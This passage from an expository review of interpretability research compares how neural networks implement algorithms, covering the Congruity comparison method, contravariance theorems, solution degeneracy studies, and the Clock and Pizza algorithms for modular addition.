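| DAS with a small neural network added in training | 81 | – | 83 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, few of them active at once. Its features did no better here than the model's ordinary dimensions, although researchers had hoped the features would correspond to meaningful variables. DAS has an advantage over both sparse autoencoder features and ordinary dimensions because it learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions.

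No method found the carry reliably. DAS reached only 65% in Llama, even in the best layer, and the results for the smaller Gemma 2 were at chance. These low scores could mean that the models don't carry a 1 at all or that the methods missed it. High scores are also ambiguous because, as Arad and colleagues warn, the non-linear methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

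Networks with a built-in algorithm would settle such questions, but InterpBench assigns variables to whole attention heads and MLP blocks, not to directions within them. Gupta and colleagues suggest training finer-grained networks to test DAS. Sutter and colleagues ran the closest existing test, in which rotations identified the formula a network had been trained to use and more flexible maps did not.

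### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, without first asking what it is. Their principle is that two algorithms are the same if exactly the same networks implement them. Nobody can list all those networks, so their procedure, Congruity, works with a sample:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. The variants should still run the original's algorithm.
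2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations. The distance between two variants is the error left when a linear transformation predicts one's activations from the other's, in both directions.
3. Check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the second network. If so, add 1 to a count. Do the same starting from the second network.
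4. Repeat for *n* rounds, and calculate Congruity = 1 − |count/*n* − 1|.

If both networks run the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to its sibling about half the time, so each round adds about 1 to the count and Congruity is close to 1. If the algorithms differ, the sibling should nearly always be closer, so each round adds about 2 and Congruity is close to 0. After 100 rounds, a count of 110 gives a Congruity of 0.90, and a count of 195 gives 0.05.

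Sun and Toneva calibrated the procedure on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it in RASP. Four sort the list first, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of those two replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats. For example, in a list of three, it would turn (3, 1, 2) into (2, 0, 1), which has no repeats, and (1, 2, 2) into (0, 1, 1), which has one.

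For each algorithm, they used strict interchange intervention training to make 100 networks, with two to six layers and a wide range of widths. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between these and the other two. The procedure therefore distinguished the two approaches across very different architectures, even though the networks gave almost the same answers.

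Two algorithms may share steps even when their score is near zero. The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compile also begins by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller, because that count gives its place in the sorted list. If Sun and Toneva's programs sort this way, Congruity distinguished between algorithms that share their first step.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on indirect object identification

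Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Other researchers had concluded in 2024 that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for IOI, and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by patching attention heads outside the published circuits, and compared activations on 200 sentences.

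Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with the circuit studies. However, Pythia-160M scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name mover heads might explain this, but they don't know.

If the result is right, someone who wants to understand how Pythia-2.8B does IOI could study Pythia-160M instead. But the result is weaker evidence than the permutation test. Models in one family share their training data and most of their design, so their activations may be similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. In the permutation test, the researchers could vary the architecture while keeping the algorithm fixed.

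They also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token in ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech after a few examples. Congruity was 0.48 over all next tokens. It was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which may depend mostly on grammar, but no different from the overall figure for articles and prepositions. The overall figure is above the 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, so a Congruity score means little without a comparison from the same setting.

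### What the comparison assumes

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect activations to algorithms. They define the distance *D* between two algorithms as the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. If *R* is the linear distance between the two networks' activations, then

(*R* − errors) ÷ (*L* + 1) ≤ *D* ≤ *R* + *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + errors

Here *L* measures how much a change in the circuit can change the activations, and *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ measure how widely each algorithm's implementations vary. The error terms cover differences between the networks' outputs and the limits of linear approximation. A very general description has many dissimilar implementations, so *κ* is large and similar activations are weak evidence that the algorithms match.

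The level of detail has to be fixed, because otherwise any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent. Both would fit the description "turn the input into the right output". In Congruity, the level depends on which changes the researcher makes to produce the variants.

Above all, those changes must leave the algorithm intact, so the researcher has to know which components lie outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva argue that this is easier than finding the smallest circuit, because patching components one at a time can identify those that don't matter. But a component can look unimportant when patched alone because another compensates for it. If a researcher changes such components together, the variants may no longer run the original algorithm, which would invalidate the comparison.

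There is already reason to doubt the published circuit for IOI. Gupta and colleagues swapped GPT-2 small's components one at a time on 10,000 sentences and found that some outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP block, which the circuit leaves out, changed the answer almost every time. Sun and Toneva left the MLP blocks unchanged in their variants, but relied on the same kind of published circuit to decide which attention heads they could safely change.

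## How far does a task determine the way a network solves it?

GPT-2 and Pythia complete the same sentences about John and Mary, apparently with different circuits. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about a more general idea called multiple realizability, that one mental state, such as pain, may exist in many kinds of physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the idea to Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were identical to one kind of brain state, all these animals would need to share that state, and Putnam thought they almost certainly don't. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Fodor argued that a term in psychology would correspond to a long list of unrelated physical states,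 so laws of psychology wouldn't translate into laws of physics.

David Lewis replied that an identity can hold within one kind of system. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" don't conflict if they refer to different weeks. Similarly, pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, and a description of how GPT-2 handles IOI can be correct even if it is wrong for Pythia. But Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that even one person, at one moment, might realize the same mental state in several ways. A network that uses different algorithms for different inputs would be comparable.

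McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reject some philosophers' conclusion that anyone interested in the mind can ignore the brain. People can play chess with wooden pieces, coconuts or a computer. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about chess from the material, but someone who has to work them out by watching can learn a lot from it. For example, if all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, they probably move in the same way. Researchers who study a trained network also have to work out the rules it follows, so a circuit can be evidence for an algorithm even if very different circuits could run the same algorithm.

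### The contravariance principle

Supporters of multiple realizability cite convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar abilities, because the underlying biology is likely to differ. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. Fins evolved several times, and they resemble each other in the ways that matter for swimming. Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why networks trained only to classify photographs predict the activity of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys' brains. They argue that classifying objects is hard enough to force brains and networks towards similar solutions. Their general claim, which they call the contravariance principle, is that the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are.

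One thought experiment compares sorting photographs into 1,000 categories with telling apart two simple shapes on a grey background. Far more networks can do the second task. In this account, task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B.

The two small XOR networks from the start of this account show how the principle works. Network A has the neurons ReLU(*a* + *b*) and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and network B has ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − *a*). Suppose the network must also report *a* AND *b* from the same two neurons. Network A can do this because its second neuron already equals *a* AND *b*, but network B can't, because both its neurons are 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), so their outputs can't be used to distinguish these inputs. The harder task therefore rules out network B, unless we allow a third neuron. Adding ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) to network B lets it solve both tasks,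 so the principle applies only when the network's size is limited.

Cao and Yamins recommend using networks just large enough for the task. They also advise against studying a stripped-down version of a task first, because it may have many spurious solutions. By this reasoning, a network trained on a task as easy as XOR should have many possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues found thousands for one such network, and the number fell at first as networks learned more logic gates.

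Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, since adding constraints can't increase the number of systems that satisfy them. But it doesn't follow that the remaining solutions are alike, because a smaller set can still contain two that have little in common. Their definition can't rank most pairs of tasks, such as IOI and addition, because solving one doesn't involve solving the other. They present the principle as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution.

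### A theorem about matching neurons

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) formalizes the heuristic. It compares two networks layer by layer, using each neuron's value just before the non-linear function. Let *z*ᴬ and *z*ᴮ be the lists of these values in one layer of each network.

The layers are weakly aligned if an affine map, which multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, turns one list into the other on every input:

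*z*ᴮ = *T z*ᴬ + constant

The map between the two networks must not lose information, but it may mix neurons freely, so a neuron in one network can correspond to a combination of many in the other. Strong alignment requires each neuron in one network to have a counterpart in the other whose value is the same up to a scaling factor.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many non-linear neurons it forces a layer to use. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and the next layer reads its output. A neuron whose input is always positive just passes its value on, so the network could do the same work without that non-linearity. Let *m* be the smallest number of used axes in the layer with which any network of the given design can solve the task to the required accuracy. If two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, and their used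 neurons are not redundant, then

share of strongly aligned axes ≥ *m* ÷ layer width

If a task requires 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 80% of the axes must match one to one. If it requires all 100, every axis must match. In a layer with 400 neurons, a task that requires 80 guarantees a match for only 20% of the axes.

The proof relies on the kink in a ReLU, the point at zero where its slope changes from 0 to 1. Suppose one network has neurons with inputs *p* and *q*, while another has neurons with inputs *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. These layers are weakly aligned, because we can compute either pair from the other. If we hold *q* at 1 and vary *p*, the first network's ReLUs bend at *p* = 0, while the second's bend at *p* = −1 and *p* = 1. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, and an affine map between the two networks can stretch or tilt the sums but can't move a bend.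 So if the next layers are also weakly aligned, the bends must be in the same places, which is possible only if the neurons match.

The addition network that mixed *x* + *y* with *z* had no such kinks, so it could rotate its two variables freely. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, using its curvature instead of a kink.

### Working backwards from the output

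The bound assumes that two neighbouring layers are already weakly aligned, which is much of what needs explaining. The zippering theorem removes some of this assumption. It assumes weak alignment between two networks only at a final layer, and shows that if the layers before it are minimal, alignment spreads backwards from layer to layer. Roughly, a layer is minimal if each neuron contributes something the others don't. At each step, the proof treats the shared output as two different sums of non-linear functions and shows that the terms must match.

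Yamins and Nayebi address the obvious objection that one network could contain extra layers that do something and then undo it. They prove that minimality rules out most such cases and that the rest occupy a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random would almost never fall in it.

Imran Thobani and colleagues found some sign of zippering when they compared image classifiers of the same design trained from different random starts. The networks were close to linearly aligned before each non-linearity, less aligned after it, and closely aligned again at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this to mean that each layer keeps what the task requires and discards what is specific to one network.

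Real networks never align exactly, so there is also an approximate version. If *e* is the mismatch at the final layer and is small enough,

share of axes aligned ≥ 1 − *e*² × (product of the *L*²) ÷ ((1 − θ)² × width)

Here θ is how accurate a match must be to count, with 1 meaning perfect, and each layer's *L* limits how much a mismatch can grow in one step backwards. If *e* is 0.1, θ is 0.9, the width is 100 and every *L* is 2, the theorem guarantees that at least 96% of axes match one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back. Four layers back, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated *L* for any real design, so nobody knows how far back the guarantee reaches in practice.

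### What the theorems assume

It is not yet known whether trained networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that the ratio of *m* to layer width is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra neurons. This evidence is indirect, and they recommend testing directly by narrowing or pruning one layer at a time to see when performance fails. The measure-zero result doesn't rule out exceptions in trained networks, because training doesn't draw weights at random. They see no reason why training should favour these exceptions, but they leave the question to future work.

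Networks A and B show that the inputs matter too. Both have two ReLU neurons and give the same outputs for all four inputs, but network A has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and network B doesn't, so their layers aren't even weakly aligned. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ReLU proof needs inputs that fill a continuous region and pass through each kink. If we add the input (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0, so they no longer solve the same task. Text also comes in discrete units, so it isn't obvious how well the exact argument applies to language models.

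The final layers must also match closely. Two language models that rank the same word first on every prompt may still give very different scores to the other words, and those scores need not be related by an affine map.

Yamins and Nayebi find that MLP neurons and attention heads should match between transformers, but residual stream coordinates need not. Blocks read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, so rotating the stream doesn't change what the network computes if the matrices are rotated to compensate. A researcher who compares two streams coordinate by coordinate could miss a real match. This is also why distributed alignment search has to learn a rotation to find a variable in the stream.

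Two networks can have similar representations and still use different algorithms. Weak alignment shows that two layers contain the same information in linearly related forms, but later layers may use different parts of it. Strong alignment at every layer is much more informative, because a description that is right for one network should then be right for the other, though alignment doesn't supply that description. The measure also counts identical neurons only once, so it can't show whether one network has spare copies of a neuron.

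### Comparing thousands of trained networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starts and stopped training at a similar error.

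They then made the tasks harder, for instance by adding channels or lengthening the delay, and measured how much the networks differed.

| Change | Differences in how the internal state evolves | Differences in weights | Differences in error on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
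| Pressure towards sparse or low-rank weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Feature learning means that a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The first row supports the contravariance principle for how the state evolves over time, which is arguably the closest of these measures to an algorithm. But a common measure of similarity between representations did not follow the same pattern, so whether harder tasks make networks more alike depends on what one compares.

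Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts the growing difference in weights, because networks can perform the same computation with their neurons reordered, rescaled or duplicated. Reordering can't explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues already allowed for it in their measure. Huang and Rajan (2026), in an article about the study, suggest instead that harder tasks force networks to move further from their random starting weights, so they end up further from each other.

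Larger networks were more consistent with each other when the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant, which doesn't fit Cao and Yamins's advice to use small networks. Small networks may have fewer possible solutions, but larger ones may be easier to train and so reach the same solution from different starting points more often. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations as they widened their networks, but they counted the explanations of each network, not the differences between networks.

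Other studies of recurrent networks found several distinct solutions to one task. Turner (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, sorted the solutions to each of three timing and comparison tasks into a handful of types. Tests outside the training range revealed differences between networks that did not show in their ordinary performance. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports that networks trained on one task with one objective developed several internal structures, although some features recurred in most training runs. Even when there are only a few types of solution, a researcher who studies one network can't tell which of its features the others share.

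When networks trained on the same task solve it in similar ways, the cause may be the training method rather than the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear map can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they kept information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of the stable states that standard training usually produces. Some of them also did better on difficult new conditions.

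### Limits from architecture

A network's design can rule out algorithms that the task allows. In a transformer, information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces the next token, no matter how long the text is. Suppose the input describes a series of shuffles of five cups, and the model has to give the final order. A person would update the order after each shuffle. A transformer that answers immediately can't do that if there are many more shuffles than layers, because each update depends on the one before.

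William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in 2023. They proved that constant-depth circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate in these circuits turns on when enough of its inputs are on. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't compute the combined effect of an arbitrarily long series of shuffles of five objects. If they're right, no such transformer can either, whatever its weights. A parallel shortcut may still work for shorter series. The limit doesn't apply in the same way to a model that writes out intermediate steps, since every new token gives it another pass through the layers.

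A researcher can rule out some descriptions before looking inside a model. If the model answers immediately, a description in which the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the text can't be right for long texts.

Some of the remaining algorithms are much easier for a network to carry out than others. A person might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, which takes more rounds as the list gets longer. It is easier for a transformer to count how many numbers are smaller than each one, as Lindner and colleagues' sorting program does, because one attention step can compare all the pairs. The algorithm that seems most natural to a person is therefore a poor guide to what a transformer will learn.

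### Preferences from training

Training also favours some solutions over others. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so it favours solutions with small weights. Leaving out the constant, the squares of the weights in the XOR networks add up to 9 for network A and 6 for network B. Rescaling the neurons without changing the outputs can lower these totals to about 8.5 and 5.7, so network B's total is still lower. Weight decay therefore favours B's formula, (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*), although both networks fit the data perfectly. If the task also required *a* AND *b* from the same two neurons, only network A would work.

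Training favours some solutions in a related way even without weight decay. The usual loss for classifiers keeps falling as the right answer's lead over the others grows, so training continues to increase the weights after every answer is correct. In the long run, the lead matters only relative to the size of the weights, and the smallest such relative lead over the training examples is called the margin. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2020 that, for a class of networks that includes simple ReLU networks without constant terms, training of this kind tends towards solutions that satisfy the conditions for a maximum margin. These may be only local maxima, so the starting weights still affect which solution the network reaches.

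The randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data, also affects the solution a network learns. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a proof about matching representations that relies on this randomness, but the proof covers only linear networks. If two networks match because of how they were trained, a different training method might produce a different solution to the same task.

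### Identical pictures from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives vivid evidence that a network's outputs reveal little about its internals. It studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows its output for every input in the task. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activations across all the pixels as a picture.

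The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and connections from one generation to the next. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then used SGD to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

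The networks looked very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and continued through later ones, and some neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network often produced recognisable variations, such as a wider mouth or a wink, while doing so in the trained network produced distortions.

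Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as symmetry, several times in separate pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature also disturbs unrelated ones. In a unified factored representation, the opposite case, each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate.

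The rotated addition network was orderly when viewed along the right directions, but a simple rotation is unlikely to explain the trained network's disorder. Kumar and colleagues still found the disorder when they looked at the network's main directions of variation and when they varied its weights in random directions. They also found it in networks that used only ReLU. These checks can't rule out every possible recoding.

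The skull example counts against assuming that ordinary training finds minimal solutions, because the trained network contained many more distinct patterns than the evolved one. It doesn't refute Yamins and Nayebi, whose theorem covers only minimal solutions. A defender of contravariance could add that drawing one picture is an easy task. Kumar and colleagues suspect the same problem in large language models, but their evidence there is much weaker. In one example, GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, with three trials of each. They accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fractured structure might remain.

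### Replies from 2026

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks with the right architecture. The researchers kept the evolved networks' sparse wiring, randomised the other weights and retrained. Some neurons then became symmetric, although training never recovered the evolved solution. They also repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, then retrained what was left. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining neurons more regular.

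Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures, even with the same number of weights left. Their own method scored above 0 on each, so the score depended on which connections remained, not just how many. The score also peaked at an intermediate depth for each picture. If this holds more widely, two networks that differ only in depth may solve the same task in quite different ways.

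Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who include two authors of the skull study, changed the training objective instead. Alongside the main network they trained a small second network, an autoencoder. In one version, it compresses each neuron's activations over all 65,536 pixels into two numbers and tries to restore them. The main network then minimises

task error + λ × restoration error

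where λ sets the strength of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this rewards regular neurons. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as one trained normally, but its neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. The researchers judged this by eye.

One experiment trained transformers on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock. An ordinary transformer with weight decay got its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 to reach 99% on examples it hadn't seen, a delay known as grokking. With an autoencoder added, the median network needed about a twelfth as many steps. For most of its training, the ordinary transformer was right on the training examples without having a method that worked for the rest, so those examples didn't determine the solution, though the full set of problems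 constrained it much more.

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. Networks can fit data in many ways, and training usually reaches a patchwork of methods first. Once predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to simplify it. A single general method tends to replace the patchwork only if training strongly favours simpler solutions and the task has a regularity to discover. Freeborn's example, modular arithmetic, meets both conditions unusually well. Most of what a language model learns is less regular, so predicting text, though difficult, could still allow many different mechanisms.

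## Which algorithm do networks use for modular addition?

Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on modular addition all learn the same algorithm. Since 2023, they have described nearly the same networks in several different ways. They still disagree even though the task seems ideal for identifying a learned algorithm, because it is regular, the networks are small, and a trained network can be run on every possible input.

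Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, *a* + *b* modulo *n* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *n*. A network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *n* − 1, scores every possible answer *c*, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

### Numbers on a circle

For an untrained network the numbers are unrelated tokens. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, or that 0 comes after *n* − 1. In a trained network, the embeddings often lie on one or more circles. On each circle, the number *a* has the position

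(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*n*

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. On an ordinary clock face, *n* is 12 and *k* is 1, so each hour is a step of 30 degrees. With *k* = 5, each step is 150 degrees. Every hour still has its own position, but the neighbours of 0 are now 5 and 7 instead of 1 and 11.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) explain in *Beyond Neural Collapse* why circles are a natural outcome. An established theory predicts that a classifier with 97 possible answers will spread them as far apart as it can, which takes 96 dimensions. For addition modulo 97, the researchers calculate that this arrangement would give only slightly lower loss than a circle, while weight decay would penalise it far more than the circle. This explains the circle that all the descriptions below share, but not how a network combines two points on it.

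### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. They concluded that it adds angles. Other researchers later named this the Clock algorithm. It has three steps on each circle:

1. Look up the points for *a* and *b*.
2. Find the point whose angle is the sum of their angles, using the identities cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
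3. Give each answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*, which equals cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

For 10 + 3, the point for 10 on the clock face is (0.5, −0.87) and the point for 3 is (0, 1). Step 2 gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 for the cosine and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the sine. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. In step 3, the answer 1 gets a score of 1, while 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

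With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the output. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by 1 scores about −2.

Step 2 requires multiplying a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because a head multiplies a token's content by an attention weight, and both can vary with the input.

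Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence for the circles and for the final formula. A weighted sum of the terms cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They also approximated the output of each MLP neuron using sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of two of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the approximation captured more than 85% of the variance, and replacing those neurons with their approximations did not affect accuracy. The evidence is weaker on where in the network the points for *a* and *b* are combined into one.

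### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its attention could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. The second network still learned the task perfectly, and the researchers proposed that it used a different method.

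The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside it. For 10 + 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195 degrees. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. Every answer has its own line, so a network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The algorithm is named after the regions around the lines, which look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

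The angle of the line is half the angle of the answer, and the network must ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. An absolute value does both jobs approximately. If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), the network computes

*p* = |*x*| − |*y*|, *q* = (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|) ÷ √2

and gives each answer *c* the score *p* cos *wc* + *q* sin *wc*. For 10 + 3, *p* is 0.183 and *q* is 0.095. The answer 1 scores 0.206, compared with 0.183 for 0 and 0.174 for 2, so the network gets it right. ReLU neurons can easily supply the absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

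The right answer scores 0.77 for 6 + 7, nearly four times as much as for 10 + 3, because 6 and 7 are close together on the circle, so their midpoint is far from the centre. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre. This happens for 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, so a single Pizza circle can't distinguish them, even though their answers are 8, 10 and 0. When *n* is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough to opposite to cause errors.

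Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. They also found that each main circle came with a companion at twice the frequency, which works best for pairs that are opposite on the main circle. On the clock face, doubling the angles puts both 1 and 7 at 60 degrees, so their midpoint is there too. The opposite point, at 240 degrees, is the position of the right answer, 8. The same rule wrongly gives 8 for 1 + 1, so the companion is useful only alongside the main circle. By the end of training, removing the companions reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

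### The evidence that separated them

On a single circle, the two algorithms predict different scores:

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on each of three circles in the constant-attention network. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the scores, and the Pizza formula explained about 99%. The two formulas have so much in common that the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the scores followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% is not a sign that the network partly uses the Clock algorithm.

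The researchers also compared the two networks using measures that don't require fitting a formula.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to a small change in the first embedding and to the same change in the second. In the Clock algorithm, the score depends on the product *xy*, so changing *x* has an effect proportional to *y*, and changing *y* has an effect proportional to *x*. These effects usually differ, so symmetry should be low. The Pizza algorithm uses only *x* + *y*, so the effects are equal.

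Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the right answer's score remains among pairs with the same *a* − *b*. It is low when the score depends mainly on *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. When the researchers kept only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain values of *a* − *b*, while the other network's accuracy did not vary with *a* − *b*. That network's scores did vary with *a* + *b*, however, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that its last step is imperfect when it has only one circle.

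The gradient result is weaker evidence than it seems. Constant attention passes on little besides the sum of the two embeddings, so the network that uses it would have nearly symmetric gradients whatever it computed afterwards. Low symmetry in the other network shows that it does more than add the embeddings, but not that it adds angles. The dependence on *a* − *b* is better evidence because it reflects what the network does with the sum.

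Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers that mixed constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour, and wider networks switched at a higher share. One very wide network with fully ordinary attention still scored as a clear Pizza. In another run, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, so many networks fitted neither description.

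These findings seemed to be evidence against the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on the same task learn similar circuits. If a small change in attention could produce a different algorithm for such a simple task, researchers had little reason to expect different large language models to learn similar circuits.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Another way to add on a clock face, where *n* = 12, uses the fact that 12 = 3 × 4. For 10 + 3, the remainders after dividing by 3 are 1 and 0, so the answer must have remainder 1. The remainders after dividing by 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the answer must again have remainder 1. The first condition allows 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the second allows 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both sets. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees a unique answer whenever the factors of *n* have no common divisor greater than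 1, as with 3 and 4. Each set of numbers with the same remainder is called a coset.

The theorem doesn't help with 59 or 113, because they are prime. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks still use an approximate version of it. They define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. For example, one of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network has frequency 17. Adding 7 to a number moves it two full turns and 1/59 of another around that circle, so 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours in that order and form an approximate coset. A neuron with this frequency is active on such a run and inactive on other numbers.

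Each frequency therefore favours a different group of answers, and adding the scores works like finding the number that is in every group. The network's other two main circles have frequencies 3 and 44. An answer that is 7 too high scores 0.99 at frequency 17, almost as much as the right answer. But it scores −0.62 at frequency 3 and 0.19 at frequency 44, for a total of 0.56, compared with a total of 3 for the right answer.

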